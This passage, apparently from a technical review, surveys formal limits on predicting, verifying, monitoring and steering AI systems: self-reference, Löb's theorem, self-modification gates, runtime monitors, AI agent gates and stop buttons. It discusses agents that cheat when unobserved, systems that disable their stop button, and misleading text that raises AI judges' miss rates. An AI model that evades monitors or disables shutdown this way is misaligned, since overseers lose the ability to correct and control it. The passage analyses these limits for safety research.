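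Foster and Young prove the result not only for players who care only about the current round, but also for players who plan ahead, as long as they value future rounds less than present ones and the uncertainty about their payoffs is small. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever rules the players use to learn from past play. That player's forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

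The proof requires perfect rationality, so it doesn't apply to players who toss a coin whenever the two options are nearly equal. It also assumes that players learn only from each other's actions, so it doesn't cover an overseer who can read the other player's code. It doesn't rule out statistical forecasts by an outside observer either. For example, if each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies converge even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

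*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that rational players can learn to predict each other under different assumptions. The players consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. If a program is written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random. Foster and Young's argument fails here because payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real amounts and the oracle can create exact ties. An ordinary program can only approximate such an oracle. The approximation can get ever closer, but the program can never determine how close it is.

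Oversight can resemble the game of matching pennies. Suppose an auditor has time to review one in ten of an agent's actions, and the agent cheats whenever it expects no review. The auditor can choose which actions to review using a random number generator that the agent can't read. Each action then has a 10% chance of review whatever the agent expects, so the auditor doesn't need to predict the agent.

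Prediction is harder when many people and systems adapt to one another. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that deploying a capable AI system widely creates unprecedented situations, so past data can't show how others will respond. The argument is plausible but not formally proven, and it gives no estimate of how large the errors will be.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

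*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) makes almost no assumptions about physics or computing power. It defines an inference device as having a setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both depend on the history of the universe, because the device is part of the universe. The device can infer a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each possible value some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

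Wolpert proves that for every device there is something it can't infer. The proof amounts to asking the device, "Will your answer to this question be no?", to which both possible answers are wrong. It follows that no intellect inside the universe could do without fail what Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which was to foresee the whole future of a deterministic universe by knowing the position of everything and all the forces. This holds even if the universe is finite and the intellect can solve the halting problem.

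The theorem is so general because it shows only that a device can't infer its own answer, which a different device may be able to predict. It rules out reliable prediction by an overseer only if the system's action depends on the overseer's answer, as the contrarian program's action does.

In a related theorem, Wolpert proves that two devices can't each infer the other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose an engineer asks monitor A whether B will answer yes, and asks monitor B whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. This rules out a pair of monitors that infallibly predict each other, but one of them can still check the other, for instance by waiting for its answer.

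### Systems without a shortcut

Running a system is often a slow way to find out what it will do. Rule 90, for example, updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. A row that starts with a single 1 soon produces a pattern that looks intricate. But simple algebra shows, without simulating any steps, that after 1,024 steps exactly two cells hold a 1, each 1,024 places from the start.

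The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to go through them all. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), Wolfram's principle is that most non-trivial systems are computationally irreducible. The principle is not a theorem, and a system with no known shortcut may still have one that nobody has found.

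Computational irreducibility has been hard to define. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a method might reach step n through intermediate steps that differ slightly from the system's own, and that this should still count as simulation. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proposes a definition that allows for such differences, and proves that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its state after n steps is faster than simulating it.

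That theorem does not show which systems are irreducible. To prove that a particular trained network is irreducible, someone would have to rule out every possible shortcut, and theorists can rarely prove such lower bounds for programs not built for the purpose. Yampolskiy lists Wolfram's principle alongside Rice's theorem as an established impossibility result, which overstates how well established it is.

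A process that is irreducible in detail can still be predictable on a larger scale. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found irreducible processes whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules that do have shortcuts. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Such predictions can help an overseer if the harm shows up in averages, but are less likely to help if it comes from one rare action.

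### Forecasts that remain possible

An overseer can still predict bounds on behaviour despite these results. Nobody can correctly announce in advance which button the contrarian program will press, but this doesn't matter if all it can do is press one of two harmless buttons. An agent that can pay only from an account with $100 in it can't spend $1,000, however clever it is. These predictions are only as reliable as the restrictions behind them, so a flaw in the payment system could invalidate the spending limit. In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics exclude some futures even after AI surpasses people. Physical bounds are harder to evade, but most are far too loose to keep people safe.

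Statistical forecasts also remain possible, as the Elo example shows, if new cases resemble the old ones and the system doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that theoretical limits may be of little use for judging what a superintelligence can do in practice, because approximate solutions often work very well and need far fewer resources. It therefore suggests starting from measurements and supplementing them with theory, but warns that extrapolations from today's systems quickly become very uncertain.

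Designers can also make a system easier to predict. They might require an agent to publish its plan before acting, and have a separate program block any action that isn't in the plan. The overseer can then read the plan to learn what the agent may do, though this causes some delay and leaves the agent less free to respond to surprises. The system can still be unpredictable in other ways. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could be confident that a correctly working program would make only legal ones.

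## Systems that verify themselves or their successors

A system that rewrites its own code needs some assurance about its next version, whose decisions it can't work out in advance. A proof would be the strongest assurance, but mathematical logic limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons the way it does.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A theory here is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can derive theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, a result known as his second incompleteness theorem. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves every statement, so if a theory containing basic arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

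Martin Löb published a stronger result in 1955. If a theory T proves "if A is provable in T, then A" for some statement A, then T proves A. This conditional means only that T does not prove A if A is false, yet T can prove the conditional only for statements it also proves.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and add "A is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove A, which means that adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves A.

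Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they will. A bounded version of Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists once k is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

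### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in theory T that the action is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that uses the same rule and theory.

1. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face or what ideas it will have.
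3. It does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
4. It therefore needs to prove in T, for every b, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves that every b is safe, including the dangerous ones.

A theory would be useless if it could prove that all its own theorems are true. It would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove any statement.

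*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this the Löbian obstacle. The paper calls an agent "tiling" if the agent approves successors much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later studied Vingean reflection, the wider problem of trusting a successor that one cannot simulate.

Unlike the agent, human overseers who already believe that T's theorems are true can approve the successor on that basis, and Löb's theorem gives no reason to think they are wrong. They rely on an assumption that T cannot prove, as mathematicians do whenever they trust a theory. The obstacle matters when people want the AI to take over these approvals and justify them entirely from its own axioms.

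### Weaker successors and uncertain agents

An agent can get round the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be the theory T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Starting with a theory later in the sequence allows more generations, but always a finite number. The theorems lost at each step mostly concern the reliability of the theories, so a successor could still be much better at engineering than the agent that built it.

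Letting agents trust equally strong successors creates other problems, even without a formal contradiction. Suppose an agent must press a button on some day, but may wait if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have such a proof, so it waits, and it never presses the button. Logicians call this the procrastination paradox.

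Another approach uses probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it knows those probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin.

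For example, let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 1/2". If that probability were 0.3, the system would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore that G is true, so it would have to raise the probability to 1. If the probability were 0.7, G would be false by the same reasoning, and the system would have to lower the probability to 0. The only stable value is 1/2. The system can be certain that the value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but it can't be certain whether the value is below 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same solution for reflective oracles.

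This approach gives up exact self-knowledge, which seems a minor drawback. A more serious one is that no real computer could run the system, as Demski and colleagues point out.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can run on an ordinary computer, but far too slowly for practical use. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices and updates them at each step so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle near 1/10 for distant digits of π that nobody has computed yet, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on many such digits. A logical inductor also learns to treat its own later prices as reliable.

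A logical inductor is not guaranteed to have sensible beliefs by any definite date. According to Demski and colleagues, its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that relied on them could approve a dangerous successor long before those beliefs became sensible.

### Tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preferences rather than proof. An agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

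Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses a complete plan for all situations at once, in a world where rewards depend only on behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every decision, leaving no decisions for which the agent has to trust a later version of itself.

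An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, the agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two thirds sure that its other choice is red, red has the higher expected payoff. The agent may therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by rewriting itself.

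Demski and colleagues' main theorem therefore assumes that these conflicts don't arise and that each self-modification changes only one response. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last assumption. If the agent undervalues its future choices by up to some amount ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε, so the argument does not amplify the error. Under some further assumptions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But errors can continue forever even as their average shrinks to zero. For example, if a bad modification looks attractive in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, this happens 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds, then becomes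 ever rarer but never stops. One such modification could do permanent damage. An agent that never wants to change itself may also have started with the wrong goal, and the stability these theorems describe would then preserve that goal.

### Automated gates for self-modification

Developers can instead put a gate between a proposed update and the running system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate can accept every real improvement and reject all other updates. The proof turns the contrarian program into an update that performs well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. A gate can fail in the same way even if it only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help if it must be right with probability at least two thirds on every update. Hiding the gate's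 code makes the contrarian update harder to write, but the update still exists.

The problem disappears if the gate tests a finite list of updates under a time limit and judges them only by what they do within it. The gate takes longer than the limit to run, so an update that ran a copy of the gate to compute its verdict would run out of time. But Moser and colleagues show that a series of such updates can still make a system worse. Suppose the first version solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update speeds up the solution to one task enough to count and breaks the solution to another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

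A gate can also require a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine rewrites its code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but misses infinitely many good ones. In their model, a program succeeds if it eventually outputs 1, so an improvement has to replace a failing program with a successful one. The gate misses an improvement when the old program runs forever but there is no proof that it does. If the old program's failure can be proved, so can every improvement on it, because a record of the new program's run proves that it succeeds.

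*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares proof with statistical classification. Suppose a classifier scores each proposed change for safety, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If a developer plans a million changes and wants the probabilities of wrongly accepting an unsafe change to add up to at most 1, the classifier may accept only one unsafe change in a million. Its threshold then has to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 safe changes in a million score that high, whereas a sound verifier that can prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000.

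The comparison depends heavily on how well the classifier separates the two groups. With the curves five standard deviations apart, the same formula gives about 600,000 accepted changes. It must also be feasible to build the verifier at the scale required. Scrivens tested one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in which updates could change 147,456 parameters. It accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but its guarantee holds only if an estimate of how strongly the parameters affect behaviour is correct. A guarantee without that condition was possible only for up to 17,408 parameters.

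### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that rewrite their own code by a fixed rule to produce each new version. For certain rules, no algorithm can determine, for every possible version, whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem and requires that the rule depend only on the system's behaviour and make at least one safe system unsafe. It also requires that a system that never answers be unsafe and remain so after the change.

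Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. This doesn't follow from the paper's theorem. In the paper's example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and the rule for changing it deletes every answer except the one to input 0. No safe system stays safe under this rule, so a program that always prints "no" is right about every safe system. The theorem holds in this example only because it also covers systems whose current safety is unknown.

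Under some other rules for producing a system's next version, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe system stays safe. Suppose a system's answer to input 0 is the number of a Turing machine, and its next version answers input n only if that machine is still running after n steps. A safe system then stays safe exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that could always determine whether it stays safe would solve the halting problem.

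Designers don't have to allow such rules. If every version must send its outputs through the same filter, and no change can alter the filter, then the filter's guarantees hold for every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can put it outside the theorem's scope, but says this also reduces its capacity for self-improvement.

### Who verifies the verifier

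Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it, which must itself be checked, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug could make it approve its own faulty code. Yampolskiy infers that AI is unverifiable, since an AI can serve as a verifier.

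The regress rules out absolute certainty for pocket calculators as well as AI, but it doesn't determine how large the remaining doubt must be. If three checkers each miss 10% of flaws, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one flaw in a thousand. If they all miss the same 5% of flaws, adding more checkers of the same kind can't reduce the share missed below 5%. Yampolskiy himself expects probabilistic verification to provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for.

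Gumbau Mezquita formalizes the regress as a theorem about a tower of AI supervisors, each of which checks the one below. No finite tower gives an unconditional guarantee, because however many supervisors are added, nobody has certified that the top one will keep working correctly.

This theorem assumes that every supervisor can run any program and also modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor could always miss something, but the proof covers only supervisors that judge a system by finitely many of its outputs. A proof checker instead reads the system's code and a proof that covers every input. The checker can be a small program that never changes, so the tower of supervisors can end with it.

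Suppose a system starts out safe and changes itself only when such a checker accepts a proof that the next version is safe and will obey the same restriction. If the checker is sound, every later version is safe. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem because the checker doesn't have to judge every possible change correctly. It can reject any change that comes without a proof, including many harmless ones. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the overseers assume that the checker's theory is sound, so the system never has to prove it. The overseers also have to assume that the specification is right, the hardware works and the system can't bypass the checker.

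The drawback is that the system can't replace the checker on its own authority. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, earlier guarantees need checking again. How to preserve them over long sequences of updates by language models is an open question.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy also uses self-reference to argue that complete control of an AI is impossible. Suppose someone orders an AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it is doing what the order requires. No behaviour counts as consistent obedience, so no AI can obey every order that people can express.

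This is a valid proof that perfect obedience is impossible, but it has very little bearing on ordinary orders. "Stop the car" describes an action, and anyone can check whether the car has stopped without deciding whether the AI obeyed. A car that accepted only the commands "stop" and "go" could obey every order it received. An AI that understands English could refuse orders that refer to their own obedience and still shut down whenever told to.

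Yampolskiy distinguishes the order "Disobey!" from orders that are merely impossible to carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The difference hardly matters to an overseer, because in both cases the problem is the order itself, and a better AI would not help.

The paradox also applies only to what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, in which the AI follows orders almost literally. If a passenger says "Please stop the car!", an AI under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place, and under aligned control it drives to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger needs a toilet. Under delegated control it doesn't wait for an order and might stop at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise. Yampolskiy argues informally that each of these sacrifices some control or some safety, but the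 paradox does not support that argument.

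## Monitoring and steering with limited information

An overseer who can't prove in advance that a system is safe can still watch it run and intervene. Computer scientists have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce this way, and control theorists have calculated how much information it takes to steer a system. The steering results rest on assumptions that even a simple stop button can violate, though some writers on advanced AI cite them as evidence that nobody could control a superintelligence.

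### Stopping a run before it breaks a rule

The simplest monitor checks each step a program is about to take and either allows it or halts the program. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this technical sense, is a rule for which every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it.

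The proof follows from the information available to the monitor. The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It can't observe later steps, so it has to halt a run that currently breaks the rule, even if the next step would have corrected the violation. It also has to act after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable within a finite part of the run.

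A monitor can enforce the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. It only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, halt the program at its next attempt to send a message. To know in advance whether an arbitrary program would break this rule, an overseer would have to solve the halting problem. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that monitors avoid that problem by waiting until the program is about to take the forbidden step.

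A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every user who requests a printer eventually gets it. However long a user has waited, the program might grant the request at the next step, so the monitor never has a reason to halt it. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor can enforce only some deadlines. It can enforce "no user waits more than 1,000 program steps" by halting the program in time, but it can't enforce "no user waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after the program halts.

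Other rules can only be checked by comparing several runs. Suppose a payroll program must not reveal anyone's salary, and it prints the number 7. Whether this leaks anything depends on what the program would have printed if the salaries had been different. A monitor that sees only one run can't determine that. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no output after the program reads a salary, but this also blocks harmless output.

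Schneider's positive result requires that the monitor can stop the program, that the program can't tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor sees every relevant step. Seeing every relevant step is hard in practice because a large system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule has to cover them all. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

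### What editing and knowing the program add

A monitor that can edit a program's actions is more powerful than one that can only halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) considers the rule that a program which takes any action must eventually record an audit. The monitor holds back each action while reporting to the program that the action succeeded. When the program records its audit, the monitor releases the held actions. If the program never records one, no action reaches the outside world, so the rule is not broken.

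This technique works for many liveness rules, but not all. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before it closes the previous one. The program obeys the rule, but some file is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions. The technique also fails for actions that can't wait. For example, a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue.

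Hamlen and colleagues study overseers who rewrite a program before running it. In their example, the existence of a file in a directory must stay secret, so an untrusted program has to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But a rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. The program then can't react to the file, and its behaviour doesn't change if it would have ignored the file anyway, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which it would have done.

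Knowing the program also helps with rules that compare runs. Suppose a loan program asks for an applicant's exact age but uses only whether the applicant is an adult. The program breaks the data-protection principle that a program should collect only the data it needs. To establish this from outside, an overseer would have to show that changing the age from 30 to 40 never changes the decision, whatever the other answers are. Observed runs can't show that if the possible combinations of answers are endless, but someone who reads the code can see it at once. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that for many rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that…", no finite set of observations can confirm or refute compliance. The paper also presents a monitor that consults an analysis of the program while it runs. This monitor can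 detect some violations of the data-protection principle, though it sometimes gives no verdict.

Overseers can sometimes use better records of a single run instead of comparing runs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an example in which one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, but information from the documents must not reach the desk. A log of only the reads and messages can't show whether it did. If the log also records which data each message was derived from, a monitor can check the rule within one run. The monitor catches only the flows that the software records, so it misses a summary whose sources weren't recorded or information that a person copies from one screen to another.

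### Gates for AI agents

Developers already put gates between AI agents and tools such as email and payment systems. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) studies gates that must decide before an action takes irreversible effect. Such a gate must stop every violation and leave unaltered any sequence of actions that obeys the rule. Ray proves that it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can recognise an acceptable history. Letting the gate make random decisions or replace one action with another doesn't enable it to enforce other kinds of rule.

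For example, a company might require that every payment eventually receives a confirmation. If the gate blocks a payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it. If it allows the payment and the agent never confirms, nobody can take the money back. The monitor of Ligatti and colleagues could enforce this rule by holding payments until their confirmations arrived, but Ray's gate can't do this because the actions it allows take effect at once.

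The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any factual questions in the rule, and that blocking an action does nothing except prevent it. The first assumption is reasonable for a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because a program can keep count. It is less reasonable for a ban on emailing personal data to strangers, because an AI judge has to recognise personal data and will sometimes be wrong.

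If the judge is fallible, the gate has to trade missed violations against needless blocks. Statistical theory gives the best trade-off possible with the available information, and combining or reprocessing judgments based on that same information can't improve on it. A second monitor can therefore help only if it separates cases that the first can't tell apart, as in Mahran's partition theory. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are some models for which no filter much weaker than the model itself can screen out every harmful prompt.

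Small error rates add up over a long task. If a gate misses 1% of violations independently, and an agent attempts 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ray shows how to use past violations to set the gate's threshold so that the total risk stays below a chosen level. To guarantee a total risk of at most 5% over 100 steps, the simplest method allows a miss rate of 0.05% per step. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble past ones. If an attacker alters what the judge reads and so adds 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate at each step, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to 15%.

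Ray tested 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, of which 35 were attacks. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, the calibration method made every judge block everything, mostly because the sample was small. Calibrating on half of the attacks leaves 17 or 18 examples, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a perfect judge. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. Adding one fixed 16-token misleading text raised the miss rate of eight out of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

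In another experiment, Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a gate. The stricter of two gates cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In matched runs on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

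If blocking an agent's action can change what it does next, overseers can't always predict a gate's effect from recordings of the agent without one. Suppose two agents produce identical recordings when nothing blocks them, but after a block one gives up and the other attempts a new violation. The second agent needs much more intervention, and the recordings don't show this. Ray gives a method for calculating the best possible gate, but it requires a complete model of how the agent responds to blocks, which nobody has for a real language-model agent.

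Checking the rules themselves can also be hard. A developer might want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that this is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up. If counters can only go up, and each is compared only with fixed limits, the problem is in PSPACE under some further restrictions. Such rules can still express spending limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

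### Requisite variety and the stop button

A gate blocks individual actions, while steering keeps a system's overall behaviour within bounds. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, proposed a limit on steering called the law of requisite variety. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely disturbances affects a system, and a regulator sees which one it is and picks one of eight responses. The law assumes that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

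With eight responses for 1,024 disturbances, the regulator must use some response for at least 1,024/8 = 128 of them. By assumption, those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least 128 outcomes remain possible whatever strategy the regulator uses. The disturbance carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty. The choice of response can remove at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so at least 7 remain.

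The regulator can reach this limit if the responses suit the disturbances. For example, a disturbance might turn a dial with 1,024 positions to a random position. If the eight responses turn the dial back by 0, 128, 256 and so on up to 896 positions, the regulator can always bring it into the first 128 positions, but can't narrow the outcome to fewer than 128.

Adding a button that locks the dial at zero would give the same outcome for all 1,024 disturbances. The regulator would then need only this one response and wouldn't have to know which disturbance occurred. This doesn't contradict Ashby's law, because the button breaks the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Cutting the power to a computer or cancelling an agent's passwords can have the same effect.

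A stop button is exempt from the bound only if it works under every disturbance. If the system can disable the button, pressing it no longer always leads to the same outcome. Stopping must also be an acceptable outcome, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. And an overseer who wants the system to do useful work still needs information to know when to press the button.

### What each bit of feedback can achieve

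Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on how much measuring a system can help a controller reduce uncertainty about the system's state. They measure this uncertainty by its entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely states and 2 bits for four. For each bit of information the measurement provides, the controller can remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could by acting blindly.

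In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because flipping a random bit produces another random bit. A controller that reads the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0 and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the reading is correct only 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits of information. The system then ends in state 0 with probability 90%, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy, so the entropy removed again exactly equals the information gained.

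If the controller also has a reset button that always produces state 0, it can remove the whole bit without measuring the state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare such blind control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. They distinguish actions that rearrange a system's possible states from actions that send several states to the same one. Only the first kind needs information to reduce entropy, so the theorem is consistent with the conclusion about the stop button.

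The theorem has to use the largest entropy reduction that a blind action can achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a system has four equally likely states. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. Another sends 3 and 4 to state 1, but moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Either action removes half a bit of entropy if taken blindly. A controller that learns whether the system is in the first two states or the last two can always bring it to state 1, which removes 2 bits. With one bit of information, the controller therefore removes one and a half bits more than it could with either action taken blindly. This is consistent with the theorem because the first action would remove a full bit if the system were known to start in state 1 or 2. A small amount of information can therefore help a lot if it shows which emergency action to take.

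Entropy doesn't measure safety. A system that reliably causes a disaster has zero entropy, while one that does thousands of different harmless things may have high entropy. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. That ability is necessary for holding a system in one chosen state, but not for keeping it within a large set of acceptable states.

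### How fast the overseer has to learn

Some systems drift further off course the longer they go uncorrected. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep such a system stable. If an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of a > 1 at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ a bits per step. Girish Nair, Robin Evans, Sekhar Tatikonda, Sanjoy Mitter and others proved several versions of the theorem.

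Suppose a robot's distance from its path doubles every second unless the controller corrects it, and the controller knows that distance to within an interval of 1 metre. A second later, the interval is 2 metres. One bit of information tells the controller which half of the interval the robot is in, so the interval shrinks back to 1 metre and the controller can steer the robot towards the path. One bit per second is therefore enough to keep the error from growing. With one bit every two seconds, the interval grows fourfold between messages and each message only halves it, so the controller soon loses track of the robot.

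Random bumps raise the requirement slightly. If they add 10 centimetres of uncertainty every second, one bit per second is no longer enough, because the interval keeps growing by that amount. With two bits per second, the interval halves and then grows by 10 centimetres each second, so it settles at 20 centimetres.

When several deviations grow independently, the information needed to control them adds up, but deviations that die out by themselves require none. A system with 1,000 variables, of which only one doubles every second while the rest settle down, needs the same one bit per second as the robot. Touchette and Lloyd derive a similar limit for chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow by some average factor at each step. Their limit holds if uncertainty still grows under every action available to the controller, a condition that a stop button violates.

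### Whether a good regulator has to be a model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which calls a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, if it minimises the outcome's entropy. They proved that the simplest good regulators always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. "Model" means only this fixed correspondence between states and responses, so the theorem is much weaker than its title, which suggests that nobody can control a system without understanding it.

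A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it responds to each temperature in a fixed way, so its behaviour is a "model" of the house with only two values. Even always pressing a working stop button counts as a model, because the response to every state is the same and the outcome is perfectly predictable. The theorem also concerns only optimal regulators, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who keeps a system acceptably safe without making its behaviour as predictable as possible.

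John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In his version, the regulator receives data about the system and must store a summary of it before learning which task it faces. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, an optimal regulator's summary must preserve everything the data revealed about the system's state, meaning the probability of each state given the data. The smallest such summary contains only this information and is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

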